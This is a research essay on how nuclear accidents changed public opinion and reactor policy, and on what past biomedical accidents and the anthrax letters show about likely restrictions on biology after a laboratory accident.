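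Slovic also argued that people can treat an accident as a signal. A train crash that kills dozens usually has little effect beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A much smaller accident can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign that nobody has a technology under control and that worse will follow. Slovic's examples were a nuclear reactor and a recombinant DNA laboratory, where scientists combine genes from different organisms. This comparison came almost three decades before biosecurity specialists started to make it.

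### Polls before and after Three Mile Island

The Harris polling company regularly asked Americans whether they favored or opposed "the building of more nuclear power plants in the United States." According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979 but disappeared for a while in the fall, when the Kemeny commission reported. In January 1980, nine months after the accident, it stood at 12 points, so a little over half of the initial loss remained.

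Opinion had started to turn against nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident. Harris polls found about three supporters for every opponent in the mid-1970s, but only two by October 1978. That month, 56 percent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question just after the accident, the result was almost the same.

Gallup's better-known polls found that 45 percent of Americans opposed a plant in their area in 1976 and 60 percent in April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island. If the Harris figure is right, most of that increase came before the accident. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, also puts the start of majority opposition to local plants before the accident.

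The polls only partly fit Slovic's idea of a signal. Between 50 and 75 percent of Americans, depending on the question, rejected the view that the accident was a freak event. Yet the share who told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe" rose by just two points, to 30 percent. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes another poll, in which 42 percent said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power and the same share said it made no difference.

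Question wording affected the results more than most of these changes did. *Resources* compared 12 survey questions that mentioned both new plants and safety, and found that opposition could vary by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question gave. At least two-thirds of Americans would have paused new plants until the safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards.

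The effect was mostly brief in other countries. In France, only 13 percent thought their country was immune from such an accident, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*. But in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, the sociologist Ortwin Renn reports that support in France, West Germany, Britain and most of Scandinavia returned to its earlier level within a year. In West Germany it rose above that level, which Renn attributes to the Iranian oil crisis. Spain and Italy, where many people had been undecided, became more skeptical and stayed so. Renn suggests that people who have already taken a side can more easily explain away bad news.

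### Chernobyl and its longer effects

Chernobyl changed more minds. In Britain, the share of people who wanted more nuclear power fell from 34 percent in March 1986 to 18 percent in May, while the share who wanted to stop building plants or close existing ones rose from 53 to 75 percent. In West Germany, support for the country's nuclear program dropped from 52 to 29 percent, although the earlier figure is from 1982.

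Hohenemser and Renn, in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition at first rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and six in the United States. A year later it had fallen somewhat, but it was still above its pre-accident level in every country.

Opposition generally rose more in countries that received more fallout, which suggests that people were responding partly to their actual exposure. Hohenemser and Renn call the response surprisingly rational. But personal danger can't have been the main reason for the opposition. In a West German survey that Renn describes, only 15 percent were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, but more than 70 percent wanted to ban or freeze nuclear power. Many respondents must have seen the accident as a warning about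 reactors in general, much as Slovic's theory would predict.

The Dutch evidence is unusually good because the psychologist Bas Verplanken happened to survey attitudes two months before the Chernobyl accident. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports that people had become more hostile a month after the accident and less so five months later, but were more hostile than ever by the end of 1987. Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* discusses Dutch election surveys in which voters stayed opposed to new plants for about a decade.

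American opposition to a local nuclear plant reached 73 percent in June 1986. In March 1999, 60 percent opposed building more plants and 26 percent favored it, according to Rosa. But in an Associated Press poll that year, 45 percent supported using nuclear energy (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*). A fair number of Americans evidently accepted existing reactors but didn't want more.

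### Comparing countries after Fukushima

Within a month of the Fukushima accident, the polling group WIN-Gallup asked people in 47 countries whether they favored nuclear energy as one way to produce the world's electricity, and whether they had favored it before the earthquake. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analyzed the answers from 41 of these countries, excluding Japan. Support fell from 51 to 46.5 percent. It fell by 19 points in Iraq, 15 in Bangladesh, 14 in China and 12 in South Korea, but hardly changed in Spain.

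Latré and colleagues had trouble explaining these differences. Neither a country's dependence on nuclear power nor the freedom of its press had a clear effect. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but this pattern disappeared when they left out China, South Korea and Vietnam. An earlier study of the same poll had found that support fell more in countries farther from Japan.

The poll also has a serious weakness, because people had to recall their earlier views just after an interviewer had reminded them of the accident. Verplanken had found that people's reports of how their attitudes had changed matched the measured change only weakly. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, avoided the problem by comparing polls from before and after the accident. They estimate that support fell by about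 nine points in 23 countries among people with an opinion. They also say that people overestimate how much they have changed their minds, but their own estimate is twice the WIN-Gallup one. This may not be a real contradiction, because the two studies cover different countries.

Support for nuclear power in the median country fell about twice as far after Chernobyl as after Fukushima, and about three times as far as after Three Mile Island, by Bauer and colleagues' measure. Countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima, and Italy reacted most to both. The researchers had figures on both accidents for only 11 countries, but they make a plausible case that people interpret a new accident through their memory of an old one. If so, the reaction to the next laboratory accident may depend a good deal on what people already believe about COVID-19.

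### Support for nuclear power in 2025 and 2026

Fukushima had little immediate effect in the United States. Gallup found 57 percent in favor of nuclear energy days before the accident and 57 percent a year later. Support had peaked at 62 percent in 2010 and was down to 44 percent by 2016, but Gallup attributes that decline mostly to cheap oil and gas. By March 2025 it had recovered to 61 percent, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

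Gallup (2026) asked different questions this March and found that 46 percent of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy, up from 39 percent in 2021 and 32 percent in 2019. Some 45 percent favored a nuclear plant in their own area and 53 percent opposed one. Opposition to a local plant has fallen from 63 percent in 2001, but it is still about as common as Harris found it just before Three Mile Island.

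Pew Research Center finds that support for expanding nuclear power has grown since 2020 by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. Bisconti Research, a polling firm that specializes in nuclear energy, reports higher support than Gallup does. About three-quarters of Bisconti's respondents favored nuclear energy in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*. Bisconti Research (2026) also reports that 87 percent of Americans expect nuclear energy to be important in meeting future needs. That expectation is weak evidence of support, because Rosa found that large majorities expected the same in the 1990s, when most Americans opposed new plants.

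Support for nuclear power has also recovered in the countries that reacted most strongly to Fukushima. In Germany, an Innofact survey in March 2025 found 55 percent in favor of returning to nuclear power, two years after the last reactors closed. In Japan, a February 2023 survey by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a majority for restarting idle reactors for the first time since the accident. So even a severe accident at home didn't permanently turn the public against reactors, though the industry had to wait nearly 12 years for that majority.

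### Whether public opinion explains policy

American utilities nearly stopped ordering reactors in 1975, when supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents by about three to one, which suggests that a loss of public support didn't cause the slowdown. Public support also didn't guarantee new reactors. It reached 62 percent in 2010, when utilities were planning as many as 30 reactors, but they finished only two.

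Other countries had similar changes in opinion but very different policies. The table uses the polls already described, so the questions differ between accidents, and the Fukushima figures rely on memory.

| Country | Accident | Change in opinion | What happened to reactor building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | Chernobyl | Opposition up about 30 points | Shelved a fifth reactor in 1986, approved one in 2002 |
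| Greece | Chernobyl | Opposition up about 30 points | Never built a reactor |
| West Germany | Chernobyl | Support down 23 points | Finished four reactors, began no more |
| Britain | Chernobyl | Support for expansion down 16 points | Approved Sizewell B in 1987 |
| Bangladesh | Fukushima | Support down 15 points | Began its first reactor in 2017 |
| China | Fukushima | Support down 14 points | Paused approvals, then built more than any other country |
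| South Korea | Fukushima | Support down 12 points | Kept building, apart from a phase-out policy from 2017 to 2022 |

After Chernobyl, about 70 percent or more of people in both Britain and West Germany opposed nuclear power or its expansion, but Margaret Thatcher's government still approved a new reactor within a year. Thatcher had a large majority in Parliament and wanted to depend less on coal miners, while West German politicians faced a growing Green party and had little need for more electricity.

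Support for nuclear power was 84 percent in China and 87 percent in South Korea before Fukushima, so even a large drop left about 70 percent or more in favor, which helps to explain why the fall mattered so little. According to research that Bauer and colleagues cite, Finns distinguished sharply between Japanese technology and their own.

Public opinion probably matters most where opponents have a way to use it, as they did through Italy's referendums and Japan's governors. Elsewhere, a fall in support may just give politicians an excuse to do what they already wanted, or make it easier for others, such as fossil-fuel companies, to influence them. Another study that Bauer and colleagues cite found that European governments changed course after Fukushima only when several conditions were present at the same time. The polls clearly show that accidents reduce support for nuclear power, but not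 that a fall of a given size produces any particular policy.

### Beliefs about the origin of COVID-19

Scientists still dispute the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, the closest thing biology has had to a Chernobyl, but many Americans have made up their minds. In March 2020, 29 percent said the new coronavirus had most likely been created in a laboratory, and 43 percent thought it had come about naturally, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020). YouGov later asked whether it was true that the virus came from a laboratory in China. The table also includes a Harvard and Politico survey from The Week's *Poll* and a more recent survey reported by Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site.

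| Date | Pollster or outlet | All adults who believe in a laboratory origin | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 | Pew Research Center | 29% | | |
| May 2020 | YouGov | 54% | | |
| May–June 2021 | YouGov | 59% | | |
| Summer 2021 | Harvard and Politico | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| March 2023 | YouGov | 66% | 53% | 85% |
| May 2025 | Mahoning Matters | 57% | 40% | 81% |

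Part of the jump in belief in a laboratory origin in the spring of 2020 probably reflects how the questions were asked. Pew asked whether someone had created the virus, while YouGov asked only whether it came from a laboratory, which would include a natural virus that escaped. People also tend to agree with a statement when a pollster asks whether it is true. The growing gap between the parties is more reliable. Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views in 2021, but by 2025 Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to believe in a laboratory origin.

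These beliefs don't show what people want done about research. Someone who thinks the virus escaped in Wuhan might want stricter rules in American laboratories, or might simply blame China. Others blame US officials. In a Rasmussen Reports survey of likely voters, published as *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026), 78 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that US officials had helped cover up China's role in the pandemic.

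Pollsters have asked much less often about research on dangerous pathogens. If a few words about safety could move opinion on reactors by 40 points, answers about pathogen research are likely to be at least as sensitive to wording. A pollster could truthfully describe the same experiment as a way to prepare for a pandemic or as a way to risk starting one. Slovic's ratings suggest that people would want strict rules for anything they dread, but they could want such rules for a few experiments without being hostile to biology.

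### Trust in scientists and support for research funding

If the warning is right, a suspected laboratory accident should have damaged support for science in general. Trust in scientists did fall after April 2020, when 87 percent of adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest. The figure was 73 percent in 2023 and 77 percent in Pew's latest survey, which covered 5,111 adults in October 2025 (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*).

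Nearly all of the lasting decline in confidence in scientists was among Republicans. Their confidence fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 63 percent in December 2021 and has barely changed since. Among Democrats, confidence is 90 percent, about the same as before the pandemic. Scientists still rank near the top of the groups Pew asks about, level with the military and well above business leaders and elected officials.

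Republicans are both more likely to believe in a laboratory origin and less likely to trust scientists, but the timing doesn't fit very well with the belief having caused the distrust. YouGov found belief in a laboratory origin still rising between 2021 and 2023, when Republican confidence in scientists was nearly flat. In 2023, 53 percent of Democrats believed in a laboratory origin and 86 percent had confidence in scientists, so at least some must have held both views.

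Distrust of scientists could also have come first and made people readier to believe that scientists had started the pandemic. Arguments over lockdowns, masks and vaccines could have produced both attitudes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see which opinion changed first, though something else might still have changed both.

Some of the decline has little to do with science. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) describes the decline as part of a general loss of social trust, and *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites research that found confidence in other civic institutions was falling too. Trust can also fall for the opposite political reasons. In a spring 2026 poll, after the Trump administration had changed federal health policy, only 34 percent of Democrats said they trusted the Centers for Disease Control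 and Prevention, according to Scientific American (2026).

Support for research funding has held up much better than trust. In October 2025, 84 percent of Americans told Pew that government investments in scientific research are usually worthwhile, including 93 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans. The total had risen six points since 2023, mainly because more Republicans agreed. But Republicans' support is weaker, since 54 percent of them think private investment would produce enough scientific progress without the government, compared with 21 percent of Democrats.

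Pew asked about research in general, so a voter could approve of cancer studies and still want to ban certain work on viruses. Virologists may therefore have reason to worry, but the results are good news for most biologists, because the strong form of the warning holds only if people punish the whole field. Most Americans had not done that after five years in which about half or more of them suspected that a laboratory had started the pandemic.

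However, public support may not protect research, just as it did not protect reactor orders in 1975. Kennedy and Kikuchi note that in 2025 the Trump administration reduced the number of research grants and proposed drastic cuts to science funding, although three-quarters of Republicans considered such spending worthwhile. Congress then worked on bills that would reject some of the cuts.

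## Case histories of accidents in biomedicine

Past accidents in laboratories and clinics give some idea of what a government will do after a new one, which polls can't show. Some began in research, others with a drug or vaccine already in use. Comparing them with nuclear power requires knowing whether anyone publicly established the cause, which work governments restricted and for how long, and whether the field produced less afterwards.

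### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In late 1961, physicians in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide.

Few of the babies harmed by thalidomide were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better tests. But the law barely controlled experimental use. According to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, some 20,000 Americans had received the drug from 1,200 doctors, who didn't have to tell them it was experimental. Ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

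Congress tightened the law in October 1962. Since 1938, companies had needed to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days. The 1962 amendments ended this automatic approval and gave the FDA control over tests on people. They also required well-controlled studies showing that a drug worked.

The requirement to show that drugs worked had little to do with the disaster, since nobody doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in serious trouble when the thalidomide story broke in the United States in July 1962. The accident helped pass a policy that its supporters had already prepared, as Fukushima did with Germany's nuclear phase-out.

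The number of new drugs then fell sharply. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect, based on counts of new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. According to his figures, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, an average of 42 such drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of about 60 percent.

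Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier growth in measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He used it to estimate the number of new drugs that companies would have introduced after 1962 without the new law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He calculated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer useless drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition.

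This method has the same weakness as the estimate that Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors, because it attributes everything that changed afterwards to a single event. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may already have found the easier drugs in the 1950s. Better methods of testing for side effects had made development more expensive, and companies might have adopted them without being told to. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide itself had made doctors and manufacturers warier of new drugs, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing."

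The FDA objected that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, so patients had lost little. Grabowski and colleagues found weak support for this. Most lists of important drugs compiled by experts also showed a decline. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up only 5.5 percent. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, though, because doctors often prescribe drugs they shouldn't, as senators told Peltzman at a hearing in 1973.

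Peltzman also concluded that less than 10 percent of the new drugs sold before 1962 were ineffective. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from that era and judged about 30 percent of them ineffective. Many of those were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman's main count left out, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But the review suggests that the law did more good than Peltzman thought.

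Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had done far more damage there, but Britain didn't require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug in the United States. Using regressions, they estimated that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

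They consider this a cautious estimate, since Britain also introduced some safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States. However, their British figures from before the law cover only two years. A comparison with a similar country is still much better evidence than a forecast from one country's past, and this one suggests that the law caused a large part of the decline but not all of it.

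Some of the delay came from the way officials applied the law. The average time to approve a drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff members told Seidman that this was because of one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the two countries and concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. His work helped persuade the FDA that it had a problem, and by 1974 he thought the agency had improved markedly.

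At the 1973 hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to argue for any particular drug but mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew the tablets a few years later.

Companies must still prove that new drugs work. Annual FDA approvals didn't return to their late-1950s level until 1996, although the agency has approved about 50 drugs in several recent years. This is the closest biomedicine has come to the nuclear slowdown, because a disaster with one product led to lasting rules for a whole industry, and the industry's output stayed low for decades. But drug companies reacted very differently from electric utilities, and by the early 1970s they were spending several times as much on research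 as in the 1950s, even as they produced fewer drugs. The FDA later approved thalidomide itself, in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a cancer of the bone marrow.

### Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver can't remove enough ammonia from the blood. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He was the 18th person to receive it, according to the magazine Distillations, and earlier patients had reported flu-like symptoms. Within a day he was confused and jaundiced. His organs failed, and doctors took him off life support four days after the injection.

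Nobody seriously disputed that the treatment had killed Gelsinger, though the exact mechanism was less certain. The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* suggests that the large number of viral particles may have been responsible. The FDA accused the researchers of repeatedly and deliberately breaking the rules of the trial. Scientific American reports that the agency suspended research at the university's gene therapy institute and barred its director, James Wilson, from running human trials for at least five years. Wilson also had a financial interest in a company developing such treatments. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told WHYY, in *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, that conflicts of interest then became a big issue in clinical trials generally.

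NIH also asked researchers running other gene therapy trials with similar viruses for their safety records, and received reports of 691 serious medical problems among volunteers. NIH required researchers to report such problems promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatments didn't necessarily cause the problems, but the poor reporting made it hard to tell. Regulators demanded closer monitoring but never banned gene therapy as a whole.

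Live Science's 2025 retrospective, *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*, gives the usual account of what happened next, which the number of trials only partly supports. In the worldwide database that *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) used, new trials peaked at 117 in 1999 and didn't pass that level until 2008, when there were 120. After another dip, they reached 163 in 2015.

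Between these peaks, gene therapy stopped growing for about a decade, but it didn't collapse. The database lists 2,335 trials up to 2015, including 521 from 2012 onward. If the yearly number of new trials rose in a straight line from one in 1989 to 117 in 1999, there were on average about 97 a year from 2000 to 2011, a sixth below the 1999 peak. Growth was probably slower at first, which would make the later average higher.

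The lost decade had other causes besides Gelsinger's death. In 2002 and 2003, doctors in France found leukemia in two boys whose gene therapy had successfully treated an immune disorder, and the FDA temporarily halted 27 American trials that used similar methods. Hanna and colleagues blame the dips in new trials on reports of harm to patients, but the dip after 2008 also followed the financial crisis, which made it hard for small biotechnology companies to raise money.

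Gene therapy also had scientific problems before Gelsinger died. A panel appointed by NIH concluded in 1995 that no gene therapy trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients and that researchers had oversold their results. Wilson later told Scientific American, in *Tribulations of a Trial*, that the death was a "precipitating event" but that the field would have run into difficulty anyway. He had an interest in saying so, but the panel's report supports his view.

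Approvals of gene therapies came slowly. China approved the first in 2003, for cancer, the European Union approved its first in 2012, and the United States approved one for melanoma in 2015. In late 2017, Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, became the first gene therapy approved in the United States for an inherited disease, 27 years after the first American trial for such a disease. PLOS's *Gene therapy update remembering Jesse Gelsinger* (2019) credits the field's recovery partly to researchers who rebuilt the viruses that carry the genes. The number of approved products has grown quickly since then, and *Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders* counts 20 worldwide.

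Wilson's laboratory turned to a family of viruses less likely to provoke a dangerous immune reaction. It identified 120 new ones and sent them to about 700 research groups, according to Scientific American. One of them is the basis of DTX301, a treatment for the same disease that Gelsinger had. NeurologyLive's *DTX301 Gene Therapy Lowers Ammonia Levels in Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (2026) reports that DTX301 reduced ammonia levels by 18 percent in a trial of 37 patients. Ammonia returned to normal in eight of nine patients whose levels had been high despite standard treatment. The accident delayed the field, but it also pushed researchers toward a safer technology, much as operators' training and equipment improved after Three Mile Island.

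### The anthrax letters and the rules on listed pathogens

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, counts 22 cases and five deaths. This was an attack rather than an accident, but the spores came from a strain used in laboratory research. In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) named Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, as the culprit. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

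The United States already had some rules for dangerous pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register before they shipped or received "select agents," a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. But a laboratory that kept anthrax without shipping or receiving it didn't have to register, so in 2001 the government couldn't give the FBI a complete list of places that had it.

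New laws in 2001 and 2002 closed this gap. Laboratories that possessed a listed organism had to register, let inspectors in, and limit access to people who had passed a federal security check. The laws barred several groups from handling the listed organisms, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction and citizens of countries that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens were US permanent residents. The list also included organisms that cause disease in crops and livestock, so the rules applied to many researchers who had never worked with anthrax.

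Researchers complained that the rules were crippling. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes the anthrax specialist Martin Hugh-Jones as saying it was "getting grossly impossible to do meaningful research." Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said new staff now waited six to nine months for access to a top-security laboratory, compared with about a month in 1998. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier, because foreign laboratories had become reluctant to share. Wilkie's *Research vs. Security* describes how Nancy Connell, who had $3 million from the Defense Department to study anthrax infection, waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

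Dias and colleagues (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University tested these complaints against the published record. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, both on the list, before and after 2002, and compared the counts with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

Most of the measures improved. More researchers published more papers on both listed pathogens each year, and new authors joined the field faster. More organizations worked together, and research didn't become concentrated in a few large institutions, as some people had feared. But authors also left the field at a higher rate, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

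Foreign collaboration grew in Ebola research but shrank in the part of anthrax research that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. That decline is hard to attribute to the rules, which most burdened scientists who kept live bacteria. Casman, the team's leader, told Grant that the laws had inhibited international work, but the figures support this only for some of the research.

The biggest negative effect was on cost. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding:

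| Pathogen | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on listed pathogens had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* research also became more expensive. If the same causes affected anthrax and Ebola research, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

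Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. After the attacks, NIH's biodefense spending rose from about $50 million in 2001 to around $1.5 billion in 2003. Money on that scale pays for buildings and for drug and vaccine development, which may never lead to a paper. If funding grows tenfold and the number of papers only doubles, the cost per paper rises fivefold even without new rules. Dias and colleagues also couldn't match individual grants to papers. Researchers did face delays, and some said their work took twice as long, but nobody knows how much of the lost efficiency the rules caused.

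*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) was a later attempt to measure the damage, based on interviews with researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories. Some institutions had given up work on listed pathogens because of the cost of security, and others had limited the number of staff and visiting scientists. Some researchers had changed topics or left the field. But Berger and colleagues found "little, if any, quantitative data" on these indirect effects, and they interviewed too few people to show how common the effects were.

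The rules also became stricter over time. Berger and colleagues trace a further round of changes to the FBI's accusation against Ivins and to a case at Texas A&M University, where a researcher without clearance caught brucellosis from contaminated equipment.

So the response to the anthrax letters was partly the opposite of the response to a nuclear accident. The government restricted the research and paid for far more of it at the same time, because it saw research as protection against the next attack. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* gives a total of 1,495 laboratories registered to handle listed pathogens by 2010, and reports that the number of facilities able to do high-containment work had been growing since 2001. (This total appears to count separate laboratories within each institution, which would explain why it is so much higher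 than other counts.)

### Five shorter cases

In April 1955, days after the American government approved Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, children who had received it began to develop polio. Cutter Laboratories in California had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. These batches paralyzed about 160 people, including relatives and neighbors who caught the virus from vaccinated children, and ten people died. Investigators quickly traced the cases to Cutter, and the government stopped the whole vaccination program in early May while it checked the other manufacturers.

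Vaccinations resumed gradually over the following weeks, under stricter testing. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to 5,500 in 1957. Many parents accepted the vaccine again so soon probably because they had seen what polio could do. In 1958, a jury held Cutter liable although it found no negligence. The pediatrician Paul Offit has argued that this precedent helped drive companies out of the vaccine business decades later.

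No accident prompted the restrictions on recombinant DNA research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

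NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned some of the experiments for about seven months. NIH began to relax its guidelines a few years later, when the feared dangers had not appeared. Meanwhile the field grew quickly. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. The episode shows that public alarm and new rules can come without a disaster, just as rules for reactors multiplied before Three Mile Island. It is also the clearest case of restrictions being relaxed as evidence came in, perhaps because the scientists who had proposed them were the first to say they had been too cautious.

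In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of viruses from about 1950, although influenza normally changes substantially every year. Most specialists conclude that it came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong. One estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000. If that explanation is right, this was by far the deadliest research-related incident among these cases. Scientists noticed the genetic match within a year, but no government accepted responsibility and no investigation settled what had happened. Hardly anyone outside virology reacted, and the outbreak led to no notable restrictions.

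The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox, which had already disappeared everywhere else. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably traveled through a duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the exact route remains uncertain. The World Health Organization had already been persuading laboratories to give up their samples, and the Birmingham laboratory was due to stop work within months. Parker's death sped up this process, and few scientists had much reason to resist once the disease was gone. By 1984 only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Soviet, still kept the virus.

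The American incidents of 2014 made nobody ill. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta worked with anthrax that colleagues had failed to kill, which may have exposed about 80 people. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent a dangerous bird flu virus to another government laboratory. The agency temporarily closed two of its laboratories and stopped shipping samples from its high-containment ones.

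In October the White House cited these incidents when it stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause work already under way. None of the incidents had involved such experiments. The pause first affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten, some because they were important for public health. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a special review for research that could produce enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Funders sent very few projects to that review, possibly because researchers had abandoned the work or because funders rarely recognized such work.

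The pause was backlash in the strict sense, but scientists had been arguing about the risks of these experiments since 2011, when two groups made bird flu more transmissible, and the incidents gave critics a strong new argument. A response limited to the careless handling of samples would not have stopped the experiments.

### How far the restrictions reached and how long they lasted

| Case | Did the public learn the cause? | Work restricted | How long | Output afterwards |
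| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Yes, quickly | Polio vaccination | Weeks | Recovered |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Yes | All new drugs in the United States | Still in force | Down about 60%, partly because of the law |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No accident | Some experiments | About seven months, then rules that NIH later eased | Grew |
| Influenza, 1977 | No | None | None | No known effect |
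| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | The source but not the route | Work with smallpox virus | Still in force | Two laboratories left |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | Mostly | One institute, with closer monitoring of others | At least five years | Growth stopped for about a decade |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Mostly, after seven years | Work with listed pathogens | Still in force | More papers, at a higher cost each |
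| Laboratory incidents, 2014 | Yes | Some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments | Three years | Not measured |

None of these cases led to restrictions on biomedicine as a whole, which is evidence against the strong form of the warning. Thalidomide came closest, but the resulting rules applied to companies that wanted to test or sell drugs, and scientists could study chemistry and disease much as before. In the other cases, governments restricted a group of organisms, a kind of experiment or a single institution. These restrictions often covered more than the work that had gone wrong, but the additional work was fairly closely related to it.

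The nuclear warning seems more apt for people in the affected specialty. Temporary pauses ended within about three years, but the permanent rules for new drugs and listed pathogens have lasted for decades, so a virologist has more to fear from a new permit system than from a moratorium.

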